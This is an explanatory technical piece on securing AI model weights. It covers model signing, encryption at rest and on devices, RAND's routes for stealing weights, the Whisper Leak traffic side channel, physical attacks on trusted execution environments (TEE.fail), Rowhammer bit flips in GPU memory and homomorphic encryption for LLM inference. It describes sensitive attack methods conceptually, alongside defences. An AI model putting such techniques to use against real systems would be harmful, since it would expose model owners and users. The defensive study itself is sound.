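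To sign a model, the publisher hashes every file and lists the file names and hashes in what Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls the manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model files don't change. If an attacker edits config.json, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. Changing the manifest as well would invalidate the signature.

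Before loading the model, the agency should:

1. check that the signature on the manifest is valid;
2. check that the signer is the publisher it expected;
3. recalculate the hash of every downloaded file and compare it with the manifest;
4. reject the model if a file is missing, changed or not on the list.

The agency needs step 2 because an attacker can put a valid signature on his own malicious model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing software, has the user enter the signer's expected identity when verifying a model. Sigstore is a free service that ties a signature to an online account, so the publisher doesn't have to guard a private key for years. Publishers can also use their own key pairs or certificates they issue to themselves, as OpenSSF explains. In that case, the agency has to get the public key from somewhere the attacker can't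 change it. If it takes the key from the same web page as the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

The Sigstore team developed the software with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer says two large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the standard. Published signatures protect only the users and servers that check them before loading a model. In the ChromaDB attack, the attacker chooses which model the server loads, so signing would stop it only if the server rejected every model not signed by an approved publisher.

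Many people download modified copies of popular models, such as versions with rounded weights. Rounding changes the hashes, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but the agency then has to decide whether to trust that person. Unit 42 considers modified copies a likely route for attackers, who could add malicious metadata to a well-known model and offer it as an improved version.

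If a trusted publisher unknowingly signs a backdoored model, the model will pass all the agency's checks, and the impostor with the yellow sticker on his glasses will still get through. Signing the training data along with the model would let an investigator confirm later which data the publisher listed, but a valid hash doesn't show whether a photograph was poisoned.

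## Encrypting weights and data in storage, in transit and inside the processor

A signature shows whether anyone has altered a model file, but it doesn't stop a thief from reading it. To prevent that, the owner needs to encrypt the model, which is straightforward for a file on a disk but much harder while the model is running.

### Locking the stored file

Suppose the company that built the benefits agency's face matcher keeps the weights in a rented data centre. Its software generates a random 256-bit number, the data key, and uses it to encrypt the weights file. Cossack Labs' *Protecting ML models running on edge devices and mobile apps* recommends AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption. AES-GCM produces the ciphertext and a short tag calculated from the ciphertext and the key. If someone changes a single bit of the stored file, the tag no longer matches and the software will not decrypt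 it.

AES-GCM combines the key with a nonce, a number that the software must never use twice with the same key. One nonce covers at most about 64 gigabytes, so the software splits a larger model file into pieces and gives each piece its own nonce. If two pieces share a nonce, an attacker can combine their ciphertexts to cancel out the encryption, leaving a mixture of the two plaintexts. The software also has to include each piece's position in the tag calculation, or an attacker could swap two pieces and scramble the model without causing an error.

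Anyone who gets the data key can read the weights, so the company encrypts that key too. It uses a master key that stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts on request but never gives out the master key. The company can then store the encrypted data key right next to the model. To load the model:

1. the server proves its identity to the key service;
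2. the key service checks whether its access rules allow that server to use this model, and logs the request;
3. the hardware module decrypts the data key, and the key service sends it to the server over an encrypted connection;
4. the server decrypts the weights into its memory, checking the tags as it goes.

With two layers of keys, the company can replace the master key by re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. It can also cut off a server by changing one access rule, although it can't take back a data key that the server has already received.

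RAND includes most of these measures in a list of security controls for model weights. The list also covers storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices, and giving access according to people's roles.

Encryption at rest works well against someone who steals a disk or finds a backup that an administrator left open to the internet. It doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over an account that is allowed to use the key, because the key service will treat the attacker as a legitimate user. After step 4, the weights also stay unencrypted in the server's memory for as long as the model is running.

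### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how someone might steal the weights of a leading model. It identified 38 routes in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | exploiting a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | tricking an employee into revealing a password |
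| Undermining access control | 4 | exploiting a flaw in the login system's encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | copying the model's behaviour through queries |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | breaking the protections built into hardware |
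| Supply chain | 3 | tampering with equipment the company uses |
| People | 5 | bribing or extorting an employee |

Encrypting the stored file helps with only a few of these methods. A bribed engineer who is allowed to load the model doesn't need to break any encryption, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Some of the other methods are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable RAND mentions that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

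RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The third class includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The fifth covers the best-funded state operations, whose teams can tailor their research to a single target. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 to 5. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest.

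RAND's five security levels match these classes, so level 3 is the security needed to stop a class 3 attacker. In general, a protective measure belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it prevents scores above 1. Level 1 uses only widely available security measures, like those of an ordinary technology company. The feasibility scores assume a victim at level 1, so they probably overstate how easily an attacker could succeed against a better-protected laboratory. RAND warns that the scores could also be too low, because most of the state operations its experts knew about had never become public.

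The size of large models makes their weights easier to protect. RAND expected leading models to take up terabytes, and copying one terabyte at 10 megabits per second, which is plenty for text, would take more than nine days. A company can therefore slow theft by limiting how much data leaves its servers. Most people who use a model's answers don't need to read its weights, so the company can also keep the weights behind an interface that lets employees run the model but not copy it. The model's architecture is much harder to protect this way, because an engineer can remember it.

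In 2024, RAND judged that adequate protection would need far more investment than AI companies seemed likely to make. It knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cited news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Outsiders can't easily check how much laboratories' protection has improved since then. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly publish much of their security planning, so outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for the security level it claims.

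### Models inside phones and other devices

Some companies run models on the customer's device, which gives faster answers and keeps the customer's data there. But then the company has to send the decryption key to the device along with the model.

Cossack Labs, which sells security engineering, describes a way to deliver a model to a phone. Each model is encrypted with a separate key and stored in the cloud. When the app needs the model, it generates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one to the server with proof of the user's identity. The server encrypts the model's key with that public key, so that only this phone can read it, and sends it with a download link that expires after about five minutes. The app recovers the model's key, deletes the temporary pair and decrypts the model. It then encrypts the model again with a new random key, which it keeps in the phone's protected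 key storage if there is one. The app decrypts the weights only just before using them.

Encrypting the model's weights prevents network eavesdroppers, and anyone who copies the phone's storage without unlocking the key, from reading them. The phone's owner is harder to stop because he can run the app normally, wait for it to decrypt the weights and copy them from memory with a tool such as Frida, which changes an app's behaviour while it runs.

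Developers can make this harder. The app can refuse to run on a phone whose owner has removed the operating system's restrictions, and Apple and Google offer services that check whether an app is genuine. A developer can also plant fake keys or unused web addresses in the app and block any device that tries them. Cossack Labs doesn't present any of this as complete protection against a skilled attacker who has the device and enough time.

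A separate key for each user limits the damage if every user has a personalised model. It helps much less if everyone has the same face matcher, because extracting one copy reveals everyone's weights. An impostor could use those weights to work out a selfie that passes. The agency would be safer running the face matcher on its own server. If it has to put the model on phones, it should assume attackers will eventually get the weights.

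### What encrypted traffic reveals

When a customer uses a model on a server, Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses, protects the connection. TLS hides the text, but it doesn't hide how long each message is:

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + *C*

where *C* is a small constant. For an ordinary web page this reveals little about the wording. But chatbots often stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model has produced it. If one answer starts with "No" and another with "Unfortunately", the first encrypted messages differ by 11 bytes. An eavesdropper also sees the delay before each message, which varies with how quickly the model produces the tokens.

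In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, could use these patterns to tell what a conversation is about. They chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 versions of a question about it and sent each one up to 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages, and tested them on phrasings of the question that were not in the training data.

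They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. The area is roughly the average precision as the eavesdropper moves from flagging only the clearest cases to flagging them all. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84 per cent and Amazon's Nova models between 71 and 78, possibly because those companies send their answers differently.

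Half the conversations in the test were about money laundering, an unrealistically high share, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the precision for one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20 per cent of these conversations with 100 per cent precision.

That projection is weaker than it sounds. For OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, the precision falls from 100 per cent at 20 per cent recall to 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 test questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce exactly this drop. It would mean 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, against half a correct one:

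0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10.5 per cent

So "100 per cent" probably means that the classifier raised no false alarms on a couple of thousand questions. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13 in 10,000, in which case nearly everyone the eavesdropper flagged would be innocent. The researchers acknowledge that they are extrapolating and that real traffic may be messier. But a government could watch the same person over many conversations, and the attack kept improving with more training data.

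They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | What the provider does | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injection | sends extra fake messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

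Batching protected most of the other tested models much better. Injection keeps answers fast but typically doubles or triples the traffic. Sending messages of equal size at a constant rate would hide more, but would add delay and use more bandwidth. A provider could also send the whole answer at once, which would reveal only its total length and how long it took, but customers would have to wait for it.

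The researchers notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding. Some other companies declined to change anything, and several never replied. The high scores date from before the fixes, so they don't describe those four companies' services today. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes current attacks impractical, though a score of 92.9 per cent still leaves plenty of information for a better attack to use.

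### Keeping the server's operator out

TLS ends at the server, where whoever controls the machine can read the customer's question and the weights. A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates and encrypts a computation, is meant to prevent this.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes how this works with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) uses Intel's version, TDX, for the main processor, while AMD's equivalent is called SEV-SNP. If the face-matching company rents such a server, the process goes roughly like this:

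1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the server's own operating system never receives.
2. The processor measures the software in the virtual machine by hashing it as it loads.
3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and sets up an encrypted link to the processor. If there are several GPUs, they also encrypt the links between them.
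4. The processor signs the measurement with an attestation key, whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The GPU provides a signed report of its own. The company's key service checks both signatures and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, the key service releases the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.
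6. The customer's phone encrypts the selfie for the same virtual machine. The model compares the faces, and the virtual machine encrypts the result before sending it back.

In step 4, the key service should also send a fresh random number for the hardware to include in its signature. Otherwise, an attacker could replay an old report from a machine that has since changed.

The agency can also check the attestation to learn which software will handle its customers' photographs, even though it never sees the weights. The data centre sees neither the photographs nor the weights. But attestation only identifies the software and doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program writes every selfie to an unencrypted log, it will still pass attestation. The agency therefore needs someone to inspect the code and confirm that it produces the expected hash.

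Most of the extra work is encrypting and decrypting data that moves between chips, so the slowdown should depend on how much data moves. A language model that fits on one GPU transfers little more than text once its weights have loaded. A model spread over several GPUs should slow down more, because the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results for every token.

The environment doesn't stop an eavesdropper from studying the size and timing of the encrypted reply as it travels over the network. It also doesn't stop a customer from extracting training data or copying the model's behaviour through ordinary queries.

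*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential-computing system, points out that the system inherits the assumptions of the processor's trusted environment, and cites many flaws that researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's versions of that environment. The confidential virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it has a good chance of getting everything. Attackers can also target the GPU itself and the links between chips.

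### A device on the memory wires

The makers of these environments promise privacy even if an attacker fully controls the server's software. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack that uses physical access to the hardware.

Their attack, *TEE.fail*, uses an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records all traffic between them. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The team built one from ordinary parts for under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

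The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel and AMD use a method called AES-XTS, which always turns the same value at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore tell when the processor writes the same value to an address again. If a program stores a secret one bit at a time in the same place, the interposer records only two ciphertexts, one for 0 and one for 1, and the attacker only has to work out which is which. By watching for such repetition while the processor performs cryptographic calculations, an attacker can recover the keys it uses. A fresh nonce for every write would hide the repetition, but the processor would have to store and fetch that extra number for each block of memory.

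AMD had already added Ciphertext Hiding, which stops software on the server from reading the encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop the interposer from reading the wires directly. The researchers extracted keys from both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and in some cases they recovered attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

An attestation key is much more useful to an attacker than the contents of one machine's memory. An attacker who has the key can sign a report stating that the approved software is running in a protected environment, then run something else on an ordinary computer. The face-matching company's key service would accept the signature and send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers used stolen attestation keys in this way against NVIDIA's GPU system, and ran AI workloads without any of the protections that attestation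 is meant to confirm.

Two other physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. Both used an interposer, a device on the memory wires, and WireTap broke the server version of SGX, an older Intel environment. Both attacks worked on DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix, SC Media reported. Both regard physical attacks as outside their threat model, the set of attacks that their products are designed to stop. The attack requires hands-on access to the server, as SecurityWeek notes, but the data centre's staff have that access, and many customers buy trusted execution environments because they don't want to trust the data centre.

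How much this matters depends on which attackers the customer is worried about. Trusted execution environments still help against a remote intruder who has taken over the server's operating system, which is far more common than an attack by a technician with an interposer. Reputable cloud companies also have guards, cameras and strong reasons to prevent physical attacks. A customer renting from an unknown supplier has less assurance, because attestation shows that the processor is genuine but not where it is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence of which data centre is running a confidential virtual machine. A key service could then refuse to release keys to machines outside trusted data centres.

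### Damaging the weights in memory

Encryption keeps weights secret, but an attacker may only want to corrupt them. The attacker can do this without changing the model file, after the server has checked the model's signature and loaded it into memory.

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and arrange the cells in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens one row many times in quick succession, which can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The attacker can corrupt someone else's memory this way while reading only his own.

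In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The card refreshes the charge in every memory row many times a second, so they had to open a row at least 12,300 times between refreshes. The memory also tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip), so the researchers used more than 16 at once. They found eight bits they could flip in the four banks they tested.

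To attack a model, the attacker first finds a weak bit in his own memory, then releases the memory containing it. A common memory manager for machine-learning software immediately reassigns that memory to the next program that requests some, which may be the one running the victim's model.

The effect depends on which part of a weight the bit belongs to. Many models store weights as 16-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*:

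weight = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

Flipping the lowest bit of *m* changes the weight by less than 0.1 per cent. The highest bit of the exponent is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the other numbers in the calculation.

Lin and colleagues flipped single bits in the weights of five well-known image classifiers. Flipping one bit in the exponent cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 to 0.08 per cent on a test with a thousand classes, about what random guessing would achieve. The other four did just as badly. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect. The attacker didn't need to choose a particular weight and could move the model around in memory at random. For one of the weak bits, it took eight attempts on average to cut a model's accuracy by more than 99 per cent.

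This would disable the face matcher but wouldn't get an impostor accepted. Lin and colleagues cite other work that used bit flips to plant backdoors, which is more worrying but requires better control over which bits flip. Their own attack also depends on the attacker and victim sharing a GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode gives a whole GPU to one customer, so it blocks this version of the attack.

The researchers found that error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory detect and repair errors, would also stop it. On the A6000, ECC took up 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. In July 2025 NVIDIA urged customers to switch ECC on (The Hacker News, 2025).

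That advice became outdated after about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) improved the attack by opening the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows used to evade the memory's defences. On four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off, the improved attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the original attack.

With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC. The A6000 seems to keep one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a different bit, so the hardware changes the wrong bit and continues with bad data. Hammering four banks with ECC on produced 94 uncorrectable errors that the card detected and one triple flip that it missed.

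Each detected error crashes everything running on the card. An attacker could cause about one an hour, and the researchers estimate that the resulting restarts would make a cloud server unavailable for 5.5 hours a day. They also found that the card keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds after it detects an error, which is long enough for an ordinary program to use the corrupted data to take full control of the host computer. The attacker could then read model weights left unprotected in memory, even if the file on disk was encrypted. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

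NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The company still recommends error-correcting code (ECC), along with the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach. The IOMMU blocks the takeover that relies on errors ECC detects, but not the one that uses a triple bit flip ECC misses. The researchers found only one such flip.

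Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program opens each row, but owners can't add either to a card they already have. An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Software could also periodically recheck the hash of the weights in memory, which would reveal damage to the model but not an attack on the rest of the computer.

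The researchers got no bit flips on the newer cards they tested or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory in NVIDIA's server chips for large models. The immediate danger is therefore to companies that run smaller models on workstation cards, and it may grow on 15 November, when the researchers plan to publish their attack code. GPUThor has no CVE number, according to OSG (2026), a security bulletin for research computing centres, so an owner who checks only numbered flaws would miss it. The bulletin describes Rowhammer as a general class of attack on memory chips rather than a problem specific to NVIDIA.

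## Computing on encrypted data

A trusted execution environment still decrypts data inside the processor, where a physical attack can expose it. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can process data without decrypting it. The benefits agency could encrypt a selfie and send it to the face-matching company, whose server would work out an encrypted score that only the agency can read. These calculations can take thousands of times longer than they would on unencrypted data.

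### A toy scheme

Take a modulus of 1,000, which means that numbers wrap round to 0 when they reach 1,000, like an old car's mileage counter. Let the secret key be 7. To encrypt a small whole number *m*, the agency picks a random number *a* and calculates

*b* = 7*a* + 100*m* + noise (mod 1,000)

where the noise is a small random number. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). The 100 is called the scale, and it keeps the message well clear of the noise.

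To encrypt 2 with *a* = 123 and noise of 3, the agency calculates 861 + 200 + 3 = 1,064, which wraps round to 64, so the ciphertext is (123, 64). Encrypting 3 with *a* = 456 and noise of −2 gives (456, 490). To decrypt a pair, the agency calculates *b* − 7*a*, divides by the scale and rounds. For the first pair, 64 − 861 = −797, which wraps round to 203. Dividing by 100 gives 2.03, which rounds to 2.

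Suppose the company's server has to run a neuron with weights 2 and 1 on these two numbers. It doubles the first pair and adds the second:

2 × (123, 64) + (456, 490) = (702, 618)

The agency decrypts the result by computing 618 − 4,914 = −4,296, which wraps round to 704. Dividing and rounding gives 7, which is correct because 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. The server did the arithmetic without the key or access to the unencrypted 2, 3 or 7.

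The neuron also combined the noise, giving 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. Rounding removes noise below 50, but larger weights can raise the noise above that limit. With weights of 20 and −13, the right answer is 40 − 39 = 1. The noise becomes 60 + 26 = 86, so the agency gets 186 and rounds it to 2.

The toy scheme is insecure because an attacker who knows a few of the messages can try all thousand possible keys. Real schemes replace the single numbers with polynomials. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) gives typical sizes of 65,536 coefficients per polynomial and about 1,500 bits for the modulus. The security of these schemes rests on the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve such equations for the key without knowing the noise, a problem called ring learning with errors.

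### Multiplying two encrypted numbers

The neuron multiplied encrypted numbers by weights that the server could read. Language models also have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, for example in attention, the step that relates each token to the others. Multiplying the decryption formulas of two pairs gives

(*b*₁ − 7*a*₁)(*b*₂ − 7*a*₂) = *b*₁*b*₂ − 7(*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁) + 49*a*₁*a*₂

The server can calculate *b*₁*b*₂, *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ and *a*₁*a*₂ from the ciphertexts, but decrypting the result requires both the key and its square. The server therefore converts the three parts back into an ordinary pair, in a step called key-switching. This step uses extra key material from the client, which doesn't reveal the key.

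The product also needs a larger modulus. The two pairs decrypt to 203 and 298 before rounding, and 203 × 298 = 60,494, which is too big for a modulus of 1,000. Suppose the agency had used a modulus of 100,000 from the start. The product then fits, but its scale is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The server divides both the ciphertext and the modulus by 100, which leaves about 605 at the original scale of 100, with a modulus of 1,000. The agency decrypts this as 6.05.

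That multiplication used up one level, and the ciphertext has no room for another. Ten multiplications in a row would need ten levels and therefore a much larger starting modulus, which would make ciphertexts bigger and operations slower.

Neural networks tolerate small errors, such as a result of 6.05 instead of 6, that would make a bank balance useless. The CKKS scheme, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, takes advantage of this by working on decimals and treating the noise as rounding error. Most current systems for running language models on encrypted data use CKKS.

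### Refreshing an exhausted ciphertext

A language model needs far more multiplications in a row than any practical modulus allows. When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the server refreshes it with a procedure called bootstrapping.

The server treats the modulus of the exhausted pair (702, 618) as a billion instead of a thousand. The numbers no longer wrap round, so the decryption formula gives −4,296, which is 704 − 5 × 1,000. The ciphertext has room for more calculations, but it also contains an unwanted −5,000. The server can't see that number, so it runs an approximate remainder calculation on the encrypted data to remove it.

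This calculation uses levels too. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating text with encrypted language models, uses 15 levels for each bootstrapping, eight for the remainder and seven for rearranging the data before and after it. That leaves up to 13 for the model. When the system ran Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, on an ordinary processor, bootstrapping took 75 per cent of the time.

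### Why matrix products are easy

A CKKS ciphertext of the usual size holds 32,768 values in separate slots, and one operation acts on all of them at once. The server can also rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every value by a chosen number of slots. These operations are enough to multiply a vector by a matrix.

Suppose one ciphertext contains *x* and *y*, and a layer has two neurons that should produce 2*x* + *y* and 3*x* + 5*y*. The server:

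1. multiplies (*x*, *y*) by the weights (2, 5), which gives (2*x*, 5*y*);
2. rotates the original to (*y*, *x*) and multiplies it by (1, 3), which gives (*y*, 3*x*);
3. adds the two results, which gives (2*x* + *y*, 3*x* + 5*y*).

The pairs (2, 5) and (1, 3) are the diagonals of the weight matrix. The same method works for a matrix of any size and uses only one level.

Much of the research is about avoiding rotations, which are slow because each one needs a key-switch. For one large matrix in Llama 3 8B, Garimella and colleagues needed 24,579 rotations with a row-by-row method, but only 272 with an improved diagonal method. Each rotation distance also needs its own key. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the user's keys took up 20 GB for BERT-Base, a small model that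 classifies text.

### Softmax, normalisation and other awkward functions

CKKS can add and multiply, so it can calculate polynomials. It can't directly calculate an exponential, a square root or a division, and language models use all three.

The server has to replace each of these functions with a polynomial that is close to it over some range. Outside that range the polynomial can be wildly wrong. For example, *x* − *x*³/6 is close to sin *x* near zero, but at *x* = 10 it gives −157, while the sine of 10 is about −0.5. A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications and more levels. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a standard bound. A polynomial can get within an error *τ* if its degree *d* satisfies

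*d* ≥ *h* (*C*/*τ*)^(1/*s*)

where *h* is half the width of the range, and *C* and *s* depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the range doubles the degree that the bound asks for.

A few of the intermediate numbers in a language model are far larger than the rest, so a range that covered them all would have to be wide. Fan and colleagues change the model's internal coordinates to spread these large values over many positions. They build the change into the weights beforehand, so it adds no computation while the model runs. They then measure the ranges on sample text and widen them by 20 per cent, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee every future input will stay within range.

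Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a layer at a steady size, requires computing 1/√*x*. One way to do this is to start with a guess *y* and repeatedly replace it with *y*(3 − *xy*²)/2. If *x* is 4, a guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472 and then 0.498, close to the true value of 0.5. Each repetition uses several levels.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. Exponentials grow so fast that no practical polynomial works over a wide range, so Fan and colleagues use a method by Cho and colleagues based on the identity

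softmax(2*x*)ᵢ = softmax(*x*)ᵢ² ÷ Σⱼ softmax(*x*)ⱼ²

The server halves the scores one or more times and calculates the softmax over this narrower range. It then squares the resulting shares and rescales them to add up to 1, repeating this step once for each halving. For example, halving scores of 2 and 0 gives 1 and 0, whose softmax shares are 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring and rescaling these gives 0.881 and 0.119, the correct shares for the original scores. Most layers of Llama 3 8B needed two rounds of squaring, and the last layer needed five.

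Designers can also remove a function that is hard to compute on encrypted data. Garimella and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with and without the GELU function, which they approximated with a polynomial of degree 127. Removing GELU cut the encrypted running time of each feed-forward block from 62 to 15 seconds but raised perplexity from 2.69 to 3.38.

### Choosing the next word

At the end of each pass, a language model picks a token, usually by comparing the scores of all the tokens in its vocabulary. CKKS has no comparison operation, and approximating tens of thousands of comparisons takes a lot of computation.

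In *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models*, Rho, Seo and colleagues (2025) avoid most comparisons by drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token stays encrypted, so the server can't look it up in its embedding table, which lists the numbers that represent each token. Instead, the server multiplies the whole table by a list that should contain a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others.

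Rho and colleagues prove that no polynomial can produce that list exactly. The approximation mixes in small amounts of tokens that are neighbours in the vocabulary. In Llama 2, the neighbours of "connection" include "zurück" and "Active". These errors build up from token to token. In one example, the model began to introduce itself, became incoherent, and then repeated "MS" for the rest of its answer. Rho and colleagues reordered the vocabulary so that similar tokens sit next to each other, which made the mixing less harmful.

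The client could instead decrypt all the scores (logits), pick the token and send it back encrypted. But the client would then have to stay online for the whole answer. It would also receive complete lists of logits, the kind of data Carlini and colleagues used to recover a model's last layer.

### From CryptoNets to Llama 3

CryptoNets, presented by Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues in 2016, was an early demonstration that a neural network could work on encrypted data. According to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pacifo*, early systems either left functions that were hard to compute on encrypted data to the client, which exposed part of the model, or replaced them with simple polynomials, which reduced its accuracy.

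Later systems handled deeper networks. Li and colleagues trace the progress on ResNet20, a small image classifier. An early version took half an hour per image, and later ones took about six minutes, then about five on a laptop. Their own system takes 16.9 seconds. Much of the gain comes from running the first layers unencrypted on the client's device, so the client needs a copy of those layers. This suits a model whose early layers are already public.

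Language models are much harder to run on encrypted data because they are larger and use functions that are harder to compute under encryption. The table compares three systems from 2026: Fan and colleagues' Themis, Yu and colleagues' Cachemir, and Gong and colleagues' AEGIS.

| | Themis | Cachemir | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | BERT-Base |
| Input | 128 tokens | 64-token prompt, 512 tokens in total | 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens |
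| Hardware | one H100 GPU | one A100 GPU | four A100 GPUs |
| Time | 366.4 seconds per pass | 1.61 minutes per new token | 192.8, 544.2 or 5,036.1 seconds per pass |
| Memory | 58.9 GiB on the GPU | hundreds of GB for the weights | 15 to 31 GB on each GPU |
| Accuracy | perplexity 12.79, against 12.67 for the original | perplexity 8.83, the same as the original | 92.3 per cent on a test of sentiment |

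The times for Themis and Cachemir measure different work. Themis processes a whole prompt in one pass, which is enough to predict one token. Cachemir generates further tokens and keeps an encrypted store of intermediate results, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the earlier text for each one.

Both perplexity results come from running the approximated model without encryption, so they leave out the errors that CKKS adds. Fan and colleagues' paper still has "XXX" where the encrypted perplexity should be. In a very small test, the team ran one prompt three times under encryption and got the expected next token each time. The accuracy figure for AEGIS, however, comes from encrypted inference.

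Cachemir's 1.61 minutes is also an estimate. Yu and colleagues timed the parts of one layer, which took 3.02 seconds in total, and the estimate multiplies that by the model's 32 layers. The encoded weights are several times too large for the GPU's 80 GB of memory, so a complete run may take longer if it has to keep moving or re-encoding them. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports running 1.4 to 2.0 times faster per token than Cachemir on a GPU. It combines CKKS with a second scheme, TFHE, and uses look-up tables for functions that aren't polynomials. It still takes 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token, depending on the model and the length of the text.

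### Where the time and memory go

Encryption makes the data much bigger. Gong and colleagues calculate that the intermediate results for 1,024 tokens, which one GPU sends to another, take up about 2 MB unencrypted and 1.3 GB encrypted. Because of this, adding GPUs can slow the computation down. When they split each ciphertext between two GPUs, as an earlier design does, BERT-Base's running time rose from 1,617 to 2,531 seconds. AEGIS keeps data that belongs together on the same GPU, and it ran 1.86 times as fast on two GPUs as on one.

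The server also has to convert the weights into the same polynomial form as the ciphertexts before it can multiply them. When Fan and colleagues adapted an older method to Llama 3 8B, this conversion took 64 per cent of the time spent on matrix products. Themis arranges the data so that the server can convert a group of weights once and use it on several ciphertexts. This and other changes cut the time for a full pass from 1,652 to 366 seconds.

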